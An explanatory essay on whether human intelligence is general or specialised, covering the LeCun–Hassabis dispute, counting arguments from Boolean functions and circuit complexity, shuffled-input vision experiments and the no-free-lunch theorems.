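# Whether human intelligence is general or narrowly specialised: evidence from mathematics, experiments and other species

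## The claim that human intelligence is specialised, and four things it could mean

Psychologists and computer scientists commonly call human intelligence general. One person can learn to read, drive, keep accounts and play the piano, and humans have taken up many tasks that none of their ancestors faced. Some AI researchers think the word "general" is wrong because people are good at only a small set of tasks, those that mattered for survival and others like them. In their view, people mistake these for all possible tasks because they cannot picture the rest. Other researchers answer that a person can in principle learn anything a computer can compute. The arguments come from mathematics, from experiments on people and animals, and from comparisons with machines, and they often concern different claims that share the word "narrow".

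### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, started the current dispute in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode of 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, a news report on the dispute, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

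Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general", but conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it learns. He was referring to the generality of the architecture, which is general "in the Turing Machine sense" if it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He counted both human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it more telling that people invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

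### The concepts behind the dispute

Hassabis's reply relies on theory from the 1930s. A computation is a procedure that turns an input into an output by fixed steps, each so simple that following it takes no insight. Adding 47 and 38 on paper is a computation. You add 7 and 8, write 5, carry 1, add 4, 3 and the carried 1, and write 8. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that only follows steps of this kind. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can test whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It starts in "even" at the left end of the row, moves right, changes state at every 1, and prints "yes" if it is in "even" when the row ends.

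Turing also proved that one such machine can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. A system with this power is called Turing-complete. Given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. No physical device has unlimited memory, which is presumably why Hassabis wrote "approximate".

LeCun's side of the argument uses a different notion, the Boolean function, which is a rule that gives a yes or no answer to every possible string of *n* bits. For example, "at least two of the three bits are 1" is a Boolean function on three bits. It gives yes to 110, 101, 011 and 111 and no to the other four strings. Recognition tasks have the same form. If a picture reaches the brain as a long string of active and inactive nerve fibres, then "this is a cat" is a Boolean function of that string. Most Boolean functions on long strings cannot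 be described in anything much shorter than a full list of their answers, one for each string.

Kolmogorov complexity measures this difference. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or rule. A one-line program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, so that string has low complexity. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the record itself. The length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the lengths differ by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object.

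Psychologists also distinguish between domain-general and domain-specific abilities. A domain-general ability serves many unrelated kinds of task. Working memory, for example, is used both in mental multiplication and in keeping track of a long sentence. A domain-specific ability serves only one kind of task. An extreme example is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the gaze steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head.

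### The specialist case in full

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out their position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They want AI research to drop "artificial general intelligence" as its goal and to aim for systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks, including tasks people cannot do. Their first premise is that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way".

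They distinguish two ideas that people confuse when calling humans general. The first is that the average educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects, think abstractly and understand a visual scene. The second is that humans are adaptable and can specialise in any given task, such as medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. They consider both ideas circular, because each defines generality in human terms and then uses humans as the model for it.

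They challenge the claim about the average adult by suggesting that one be asked to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This is a weak argument about breadth, because someone can do a great many things tolerably and none of them superbly, and the grandmaster and Beethoven were human too. Their case against human adaptability is better. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom they take as the peak of human adaptation to chess, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, and many animals do things, such as echolocation, that people cannot do well. They conclude that people have "specialized adaptation", an extraordinary ability to learn within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. Their whole position depends on that last restriction, but they support it with a citation to an AI textbook and no experiment. It is also hard to say whether a task like plumbing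 falls within that range.

Their answer to Hassabis begins with two definitions. Universal intelligence, a term from the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. General intelligence, as they read Hassabis, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans have neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but they argue that even if brains were, people with finite memory, time and attention would still handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

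Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems specialise, so part of the disagreement is about what "general" means. He uses it for what an architecture could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues use it for what a person can do with one lifetime and one brain. They also offer a psychological explanation, that "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". This would explain the feeling if people were narrow, but it isn't evidence that they are narrow, because a mind with no blind spots would feel general too.

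### Earlier versions of the claim

LeCun had argued much the same in a 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, where he called human intelligence "very, very specialized" and gave what he described as a quasi-mathematical demonstration. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. He imagined cutting the optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order, so that every bit of information still arrives. LeCun predicted that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy, because its neurons connect mainly to their neighbours and signals from adjacent points in the world would now arrive far apart. He also argued that the visual cortex can compute only a minute share of the 2^(2^1,000,000) Boolean functions that a million fibres allow.

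His interviewer objected that the brain seems impressively capable of adjusting. LeCun answered that people think themselves general because they are general over everything they can apprehend, and they cannot imagine tasks outside their comprehension. He compared what they cannot apprehend to heat. A physicist describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and heat is the name for the energy in molecular motions that nobody tracks. Those motions might have a strong structure that people are not wired to perceive. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun used the same argument to explain his group's choice of name at Meta. He said they preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

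François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library for neural networks, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", he argued against the idea that an AI could improve itself without limit. In the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet calls intelligence "situational", meaning that the brain is one piece of a system that also includes the body, the surroundings, other people and culture. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and that human intelligence "is specialized in the problem of being human". He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor would survive more than a few days.

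Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that the human motor cortex might never master eight arms. But he expected that a person at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate effort, much as people learn to fly aeroplanes. On this view, the limits of one part of the brain need not limit what a person can learn to do.

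Yudkowsky also argued that generality comes in degrees, using methods for predicting coin tosses as an example. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works well only for a coin with that bias. A rule that estimates the chance from past tosses does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for coins with other biases. A person is more general still. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person sees the pattern, while the estimating rule settles on a one-third chance of heads. The most general method in his ranking is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that nobody could run. It favours explanations with short programs and can learn any sequence that a short program generates. The ranking assumes a world with regularities, as ours has. If Yudkowsky is right, showing that people are not universal doesn't settle how general they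 are.

Chollet (2019) partly answers this with a later, more careful statement in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what the learner knew at birth, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Human bodies, he notes, evolved for something like running on the savanna but can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. They are still useless on Venus, in the atmosphere of Jupiter and in nearly all the rest of the universe. He argues that cognition is likewise "general" in a limited sense but highly specialised on a wider view. He rejects both the idea that the mind is a set of programs written by evolution and the idea that it is a blank slate. He thinks people learn some things so fast because they have inborn assumptions about objects, space, number and other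 agents.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite Chollet as largely agreeing with them and object mainly to his calling anything limited "general". A larger difference is that Chollet thinks people reach far beyond the tasks that guided their evolution, which he finds remarkable, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues think people can adapt only within the range of those tasks. Chollet also distinguishes a lone person from people who use outside tools or pool their efforts over generations. Someone with a pencil and paper, for example, is a different computing system from someone without. Chollet thinks such help makes people more general, though they never approach universality.

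### Four senses of "narrow"

Writers on AI have mostly used "narrow" loosely. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who describes narrow AI as performing "particular functions" that once needed human intelligence. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose examples are bat sonar, calculator arithmetic and chess programs. This usage is good enough for sorting products, but it doesn't settle what would make a human being narrow. The arguments above contain at least four answers.

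LeCun's count of Boolean functions and Hassabis's reply about Turing machines both concern coverage, the share of all functions that a person could represent or learn. Coverage depends on the task space, meaning the set of tasks to which a claim about generality applies, and on the weight given to each task. Arbitrary lists make up almost all of the total if every Boolean function on a million bits counts equally, but they hardly matter if tasks are weighted by how often they occur in the world. Once the parties have fixed the task space and the limits on time and memory, only mathematics can settle a question of coverage, because no experiment could sample enough functions to make a difference.

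The shuffled optic nerve illustrates a different sense of specialisation, learning bias, in which people learn some functions more or less easily than the functions' simplicity predicts. Shuffling the fibres destroys no information and makes no task impossible in principle, but LeCun claims that the brain can learn from one arrangement and not from another. Experiments can decide whether people have such a bias, because researchers can teach them rules of known complexity and look for equally complex rules that differ in difficulty. However, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every case, so experimenters have to use substitutes, such as the length of the shortest formula in a chosen notation, and a rule that looks simple in one notation may look complicated in another.

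Carlsen's defeats by computers are an example of distance from the best possible, meaning how far human performance on a task falls short of what is achievable. To measure it, a researcher needs a score and either a proven optimum or a better performer, which may be an algorithm, an animal or a machine. A better performer proves that there is a gap, but the researcher needs the optimum to measure its full size.

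Evolutionary arguments usually point to a dedicated mechanism, a part of the mind that evolved for one kind of task and serves little else. Chollet's example is a system of cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, which he says evolved for two-dimensional navigation. He links it to the fact that people are good at two-dimensional puzzles, much worse at three-dimensional ones and effectively unable to solve four-dimensional ones. The relevant evidence is biological and psychological: injuries that remove one ability and spare the rest, skills that infants show before they could have learned them, parallels in other species, and how closely different abilities correlate across individuals. Theorems about computation and the strength of chess programs have no bearing on whether such a mechanism exists.

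A single ability can be specialised in some of these four senses and not in others. When a man recognises his sister in a photograph, he is computing one Boolean function of the pixels, "This is my sister". Even if he knows several thousand faces, he has learned only several thousand functions out of a number too large to write down. That is a minute fraction of the possible functions, but any computer that anyone could build would also cover only a minute fraction.

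People have a strong learning bias in favour of faces. A program that recognises one woman from any angle and in any light is long, yet people learn to do this without trying. Nobody learns to see at a glance whether a photograph has an even number of dark pixels, although a program that checks this is very short. Any face-recognition program would need only one more short instruction to turn a photograph upside down, but people recognise inverted faces much less well than upright ones, and inversion impairs their recognition of faces more than of most other objects.

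How far he falls short of the best possible performance depends on the face. He recognises his sister almost perfectly, but he would make many mistakes matching strangers to their passport photographs, and good software would make fewer. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but can still recognise most other things, which suggests that face recognition has a separate mechanism. Psychologists disagree about whether this mechanism evolved for faces or is a general system for telling similar things apart that years of practice have tuned to faces. If practice is the explanation, the man has a strong bias towards faces but no mechanism that evolved for them.

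### Limited, specialised and optimised

"Specialised" is often used to mean "limited" or "optimised". A mind is limited if it cannot do everything, specialised if it is better at some things than its general ability explains, and optimised if it comes close to the best possible performance at those things. Chollet gives an example of each, though he does not sort them this way.

People cannot multiply two 10-digit numbers in their heads, because the task needs more working memory than they have. This limit is not evidence of specialisation, since a perfectly general-purpose system with the same working memory would fail too.

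The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points, provides the other two. When the points are few and lie on a flat map, people quickly find routes close to the shortest, so on those maps they are close to optimised. If they are asked for the longest route instead, their performance drops sharply, and they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. The points and the person's memory are the same in both tasks, so a shortage of memory alone would not obviously explain the drop. Chollet's explanation is that finding short routes resembles finding one's way on foot and finding long ones does not. This argument for specialisation is of a different kind from the argument about multiplication.

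A mind can also be specialised without being optimised. For example, a person may be far better at recognising faces than other patterns and still do worse than software. Carlsen's defeats show that people are not optimised for chess, but showing that people are specialised would also require tasks at which they do better than their general ability predicts. Goldfeder and colleagues look for such tasks in Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. But the paradox compares people with computers, so the difference might reflect how computers work as much as how people do. A firmer test would compare people with a general-purpose learner that has the same memory, time and experience, and someone would first have to specify what such a learner could do.

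## Counting the functions a brain could represent

LeCun's most exact argument for human specialisation compares the number of yes-or-no tasks that could be defined on the signals from one eye with the number that a brain could be set up to answer. The arithmetic is correct, and the second number is vanishingly small compared with the first. But the same arithmetic gives much the same result for any physical system, so it is harder to say what follows about people.

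### From three bits to a million

Three bits can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different strings, from 000 to 111. A Boolean function on three bits assigns yes or no to each string, so a table with eight rows specifies it completely. Each row can hold either answer, whatever the other rows contain, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables. These include the table for "at least two of the three bits are 1" and any table that someone fills in by tossing a coin eight times.

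With *n* bits there are 2^n rows and 2^(2^n) functions. Each extra bit doubles the number of rows and therefore squares the number of functions. Four bits allow 65,536 functions and five allow about 4.3 billion. Nine bits, enough for a black-and-white picture three pixels wide and three high, allow about 10^154 functions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

LeCun applies this to sight. He treats each of the million fibres from one eye as either active or inactive, so the signal at one moment is a string of a million bits. A visual task is a yes-or-no question about that string, such as whether the picture contains a cat. There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings, a number with 301,030 digits, and so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. In his 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he understated his case by giving the number of tasks as 2^1,000,000, which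 is the number of strings.

LeCun's simplifications also understate the number of possible tasks, although his argument needs that number to be large. A real fibre sends a train of pulses, and in a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. That is 160 bits per fibre each second, so a task that depends on one second of signal has 160 million input bits instead of one million. Allowing a thousand possible answers instead of two would make the exponent about ten times larger.

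### LeCun's ceiling for the brain

When Hassabis objected that brains are general in the Turing machine sense, LeCun replied with an upper limit on the number of functions a brain can represent. He assumed 10^14 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another, and 32 bits to record the strength of each. A complete record of a brain then takes 3.2×10^15 bits, or about 400 terabytes, which can be set in 2^(3.2×10^15) different ways. Each setting describes a brain that computes one function, provided there is a fixed way to read off its yes-or-no answer. Brains can therefore represent at most 2^(3.2×10^15) functions, and probably far fewer, because many different settings would give the same answers.

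The estimate is rough. For example, it leaves out which neurons connect to which. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so recording the wiring would roughly double the total. Some estimates of the number of synapses are also ten times higher than LeCun's. These differences don't affect the comparison, because the brain's exponent has 16 digits and the exponent for the number of possible functions has 301,030. A brain with a trillion times as much storage could still represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the functions, as Goldfeder and colleagues put it.

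Letting the brain make mistakes doesn't help either. Suppose a brain covers a function if it gives the right answer for just 51 per cent of the strings. Any given brain agrees with a typical function on almost exactly half of the strings, as random guesses would, and there are far too few possible brains for one of them to reach 51 per cent by chance on more than a tiny fraction of functions.

### Shannon's theorem about circuits

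Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had used the same kind of counting to study networks of switches in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). In its modern form, his result is that almost every Boolean function of *n* bits needs a circuit of about 2^n/n gates. Each gate does one elementary operation. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

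In *Lecture 1* of a course on circuit complexity, Rossman and Li (2019) give a proof that counts circuits much as LeCun counts brains. A description of a circuit with *s* gates has to state each gate's type and where its two inputs come from. Identifying one source among *s* gates takes about log2(s) bits, so each gate's two inputs take about 2 × log2(s) bits. Half of this is redundant, because renumbering the gates changes the description but not the circuit. Specifying the circuit itself therefore takes roughly s × log2(s) bits.

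The table of a function contains 2^n bits, one for each row. Describing a circuit with *s* gates takes roughly *s* log2(*s*) bits, which is a little less than 2^n when *s* is 2^n/n. With fewer gates, there are too few circuits to compute every function. Rossman and Li calculate that, for *n* of at least 100, circuits with up to 2^n/n gates can compute no more than one function in 2^(2^n/n).

Oleg Lupanov later showed that about 2^n/n gates are enough for every function. *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) states this result together with the earlier one, that most functions need at least about 2^n/n gates. A typical function therefore needs about as many gates as the hardest one.

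Familiar functions are far from typical. A circuit that tests whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s needs only about three million AND and OR gates, while a typical function on a million bits needs about 10^301,024. Long before his exchange with Hassabis, LeCun (2009) used this contrast in lecture slides to argue for neural networks with many layers. He pointed out that the odd-or-even test takes few gates in a deep circuit but exponentially many in a circuit with only two layers. He added, as "bad news", that almost all Boolean functions need exponentially many gates in a two-layer circuit.

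### A computer the size of the universe

Shannon's theorem isn't specific to brains, and LeCun's count applies to any machine with a limited number of settings. The largest computer that physics allows would be made of everything in the universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated its capacity in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). A system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second, and its entropy limits how many bits it can hold. Lloyd combined these limits with the density and age of the universe to estimate that the matter in the observable universe can hold about 10^90 bits, or the whole universe about 10^120 if gravity can also store information. He estimated that it can have performed about 10^120 operations since the big bang.

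A system needs at least 2^(2^n) different settings, and therefore at least 2^n bits of storage, to represent every yes-or-no function on *n* bits. Each system's storage therefore limits how large *n* can be. The last column converts this limit into the largest square black-and-white picture for which the system could, in principle, represent every possible yes-or-no question.

| System | Storage in bits | Largest *n* with room for every function | Largest square picture |
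|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain, by LeCun's figures | 3.2×10^15 | 51 | 7 × 7 pixels |
| All human-made computers in 2001, by Lloyd's high estimate | 10^21 | 69 | 8 × 8 pixels |
| All matter in the observable universe | 10^90 | 298 | 17 × 17 pixels |
| The observable universe with gravity included | 10^120 | 398 | 19 × 19 pixels |
| What LeCun's optic nerve would require | 10^301,030 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 × 1,000 pixels |

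Replacing the brain with the whole universe raises the limit from pictures 7 pixels wide to pictures 17 or 19 pixels wide. For inputs of a million bits, both could represent almost none of the possible functions. The universe has not existed long enough for each possible string of that length to be examined even once.

The count only ranks systems by how much they can store, so it cannot show that people are narrower than anything else. The rankings are also odd. Twenty hard drives of 20 terabytes each hold as many bits as the brain in LeCun's argument, so they would be as general as a person.

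Goldfeder and colleagues could accept this, since they hold that nothing with finite resources can be general and that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. The count would refute someone who believed that people can do literally any task, but Hassabis had already granted that finite systems must specialise. LeCun's conclusion in 2019 that people are "ridiculously specialized" suggests that something else could be less specialised, but by this count nothing that could exist is appreciably less so.

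### What the missing functions are

Counting short programs proves that nearly all the functions a brain cannot represent are tables without any pattern. A function on ten bits has a table of 1,024 answers, which takes 1,024 bits to write out, so there are 2^1,024 such functions. There are fewer than 2^924 programs shorter than 924 bits. Hence fewer than one function in 2^100, about one in 10^30, has a program more than 100 bits shorter than its table. The same holds for functions on a million bits, where the table has about 10^301,030 rows and a saving of 100 bits is negligible compared with the table's length.

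The only way to learn such a function is to memorise it row by row. Someone who knows seven of the eight answers in a three-bit table still cannot infer the last one, because two of the 256 functions match those seven answers, and one gives yes for the eighth while the other gives no. The no-free-lunch theorem builds on this idea and shows that all learners do equally well on average when every possible task counts equally. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) introduces the theorem by counting the ways to label pictures in the same manner, and notes that people still learn very efficiently.

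Failing at a patternless table is hardly a failure of intelligence, since the table contains nothing to understand. LeCun came close to this point in 2019, when he compared his argument to Kolmogorov complexity and said that every string of bits is random except the ones a person can actually write down. But he had just used a comparison to heat to suggest that the world might contain strong structure that people are not wired to perceive. The count rules out such structure for nearly all functions, because it covers every pattern that any program could exploit, whether or not a human could see it.

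There could still be many patterned functions that people cannot learn, but LeCun's ceiling does not help identify them. There are fewer than 2^(3.2×10^15) programs shorter than 3.2×10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes. A brain with LeCun's number of settings would therefore have enough to assign a different one to every function that such a program can compute. Real brains surely come nowhere near representing all these functions. The reasons must lie in how brains are organised, how they learn and how fast they work, which the count does not include.

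The ceiling is also high enough to cover the pictures a person sees in a lifetime. Someone who saw ten new pictures a second, for 16 hours a day over 80 years, would see about 17 billion. Storing a yes or a no for each would take about two gigabytes. By LeCun's figures, a brain could store any set of labels for those pictures, even one chosen by coin tosses, though nobody could learn such a list. The number of possible tasks exceeds the brain's capacity only because LeCun includes answers for pictures that no one will ever see, nearly all of which look like television static.

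Physicists have asked the same question about artificial neural networks, which also have far fewer settings than there are functions. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) answer that networks work well for only a tiny fraction of all possible data, but that the laws of physics confine natural images, sounds and text to a tiny fraction too. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that trained networks may not be computing simple, familiar functions, and that simplicity in physics does not by itself explain success at recognising images. The objection is fair, but it concerns why the two fractions overlap and gives no reason to weight all functions equally.

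*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) suggests that functions were never equally likely to arise in nature. Molecules can form simple computing machines, and may have done so even before life began, so functions with small circuits would have turned up more often than others. Evolution could then select among the functions with small circuits.

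### Scrambling the optic nerve

LeCun makes a better case for specialisation when he imagines an operation in which a device shuffles the fibres of the optic nerve into a fixed random order. He names a specific task that people would fail at, and the task has a lot of pattern.

The shuffled task is barely more complex than the original. A million fibres can be arranged in a million factorial orders, and specifying one of them takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. A program that finds cats in the shuffled signal therefore needs only the original program and a 2.3-megabyte list of where each fibre went. By Shannon's measure the two tasks are exactly equal, because the same circuit can do both with its input wires attached in a different order and no extra gates.

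Some rearrangements of an image can be described by a short rule instead of a list of where each pixel goes. *Kaleidoscope* (2020) describes an experiment on colour photographs 32 pixels wide and 32 high. The experimenters wrote each row and column number in binary and reversed the digits to get its new position. Row 0 (00000) stays where it is, while row 1 (00001) moves to row 16 (10000). This one-sentence rule sends neighbouring pixels far apart.

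If people can learn to see normally but not through the device, the cause would be a learning bias rather than a shortage of storage or the complexity of the task. LeCun attributes this bias to the local wiring of the visual cortex. Normally, a neuron receives signals from adjacent points in the scene and can detect an edge or a corner there. After the fibres are shuffled, its inputs come from points all over the picture. He described the brain's hardware as built for "the locality of the real world".

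Experimenters have tried the equivalent on machines. In a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers receives input from a small patch of the picture, somewhat like a neuron in the visual cortex. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports that one such network learned to identify handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. When the experimenters shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the network learned more slowly and remained less accurate. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer, did almost equally well on normal and shuffled digits, and on the shuffled ones it beat the convolutional network throughout training.

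The loss can be small, however. *Position* (2025) reports that a much deeper convolutional network, tested on the same kind of digits, had an error rate between 1.4 and 2.5 per cent on normal pictures, depending on the details of training. The rate was between 4.1 and 6.0 per cent when every picture was shuffled in the same way, and about 45 per cent when each was given its own random shuffle. Handwritten digits are an easy test, and shuffling might do more damage with photographs of busy scenes. Even so, these results support the view that local wiring makes shuffled pictures harder to learn, but not impossible, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's "no way in hell".

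A learner can also discover the shuffle and undo it. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so pixels that vary together were probably neighbours before the shuffle. In *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues found that about a thousand pictures are enough to recover the approximate positions of about a thousand pixels. The *Kaleidoscope* experiment instead placed an extra layer in front of a convolutional network and trained that layer to put the pixels back in order.

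LeCun's prediction therefore depends on whether the cortex, particularly in infancy, can rewire itself enough to do something similar. Theory cannot settle that, and biologists and psychologists have only experimented with less drastic changes to inputs than his operation. His prediction also concerns only the visual cortex. A person who saw only noise through the device could still, in principle, work out the order of the fibres by applying Le Roux and colleagues' method to a printed record of the signals, though it would take an extremely long time.

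According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), methods that ignore the order of the pixels search for patterns in all possible images, including random ones, when they could concentrate on the much smaller set that looks natural to people. Full connection also takes a lot of wiring. Connecting each of a million fibres to each of a million neurons would use 10^12 synapses in a single layer, which is one per cent of LeCun's total for the brain.

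Local wiring uses fewer resources and helps with any picture in which adjacent points tend to belong to the same object. If LeCun is right about the operation, human vision is specialised for such pictures, which include almost every scene people see, from a savanna to a page of algebra.

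## No-free-lunch theorems and the structure of the real world

Local wiring helps a learner with ordinary pictures but handicaps it with shuffled ones. In the 1990s the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved that every learner faces such a trade-off. If all possible tasks count equally, a learner's losses on some tasks exactly cancel its gains on the others. Some researchers conclude that no intelligence can be general. Others reply that possible tasks do not all arise equally often in the real world.

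### A case small enough to check by hand

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered learners that are given the right answers for some inputs and have to guess the rest. He scored only the guesses, since any learner with a memory can repeat the answers it was given. For yes-or-no tasks, his theorem implies that every learner gets 50 per cent of these guesses right, averaged over all possible functions from inputs to answers.

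A learner trying to identify one of the 256 Boolean functions on three bits might be given four of its eight answers: no for 000 and 001, and yes for 011 and 111. Each of the other four strings (010, 100, 101 and 110) could still have either answer, so 2^4 = 16 functions match the data. Two of these are "at least two of the three bits are 1" and "the middle bit is 1", which disagree about 010 and 101.

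If the learner bets on "at least two", it guesses no, no, yes, yes for the four new strings. Here is how those guesses fare against the 16 candidates:

| Correct guesses out of 4 | Number of functions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average score is two out of four. A learner that predicts from the middle bit gets the same table of scores, and so does one that always guesses yes, because each possible combination of the other four answers occurs in exactly one of the 16 functions. The same is true whatever the first four answers are, so the average over all 256 functions is 50 per cent.

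Scientists often choose between methods by testing each on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that, averaged over all possible functions, keeping the one that does worst would work just as well.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a companion theorem about search, where the aim is to find a good option, such as the highest point in a landscape, by checking one place at a time. They measured effort by the number of different places checked, not computing time. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that climbs hills finds high ground no sooner than one that walks downhill or picks places at random. For example, three places, each of height 0 or 1, give eight possible landscapes. The first check finds a 1 in four of them, and the second finds a 1 in two of the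 remaining four. Any method therefore finds a 1 within two checks in six of the eight landscapes.

The search theorem can hold for a smaller set of landscapes than all conceivable ones. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that it holds for a set of equally likely landscapes exactly when every way of shuffling a landscape's heights among its places gives another landscape in the set. A set containing only gently sloping landscapes fails this condition, because shuffling turns slopes into jagged noise. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

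### The argument against general intelligence

Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence." He wrote that we know this "for a fact" because no algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems (quoted in a reply that MIRI published).

Goldfeder and colleagues apply the theorem to definitions of artificial general intelligence. They argue that any definition covering everything computable is infeasible, since no single method works best for every problem. They make the same point in terms of resources, arguing that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it at those. They would not expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic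 gains in the first task because its designers built it for that purpose.

Specialists have no advantage under the theorem, however. Over all possible tasks, AlphaFold would also average 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. Like the count of functions, the theorem cannot be used to rank people as narrower than anything else.

The energy argument does favour specialists, but it assumes that each task requires its own energy. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply any pair of numbers without learning anything more. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help one another, and add that unrelated tasks can interfere when one network has to learn them all. The theorem doesn't establish how much real tasks have in common, because that depends on what the world is like.

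### The assumption that all tasks count equally

Weighting all functions equally assumes in advance that experience teaches nothing, which is why all learners then perform equally well on average. If all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, for example, a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as a thousand and one heads. Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to Chollet that anyone who starts from this assumption will still put the chance of another head at 50 per cent after seeing a thousand in a row. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) develops the same objection.

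Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems a practitioner faces certainly do not have a flat distribution. They defended the theorem by arguing that knowing the world has some structure does not tell anyone which learner to use, because the learner has to fit the particular structure. Wolpert also showed that all learners tie again if one averages over all possible ways of weighting the tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average treats all weightings as equally likely, which applies the same doubtful assumption to weightings instead of tasks. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes equal weighting as a tool for proving results about other weightings and denies that the theorems are an argument for using it.

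A weaker theorem holds without any weighting. For every learner that relies on data alone, there is a task at which it fails and some other learner succeeds. If people are learners of this kind, there must be learnable tasks that they cannot learn. This gives only very weak support to the view of LeCun and his co-authors, because the learner that succeeds may be a device that produces the right answers to that one task from the start and can do nothing else.

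Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that the theorems apply to everyday human reasoning, which may not follow a fixed rule from data to conclusions. Even many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data, a model of the problem. In the three-bit example, a learner who knows that only one bit matters can reduce the 16 candidates to one, "the middle bit is 1". People often get this kind of hint from a teacher or the setting. One could count the hint as more data, and then the theorem applies again, but the hint is informative only because some functions are more likely than others in the real world.

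### People on the Moon

Yudkowsky's main example against Chollet was that people can walk on the Moon, although none of their ancestors lived there. He said this was possible because the Moon and the Earth have things in common, such as the charge of an electron and the usefulness of past experience as a guide to the future. People would be helpless in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but he saw no reason to consider that when judging how general they are in this one.

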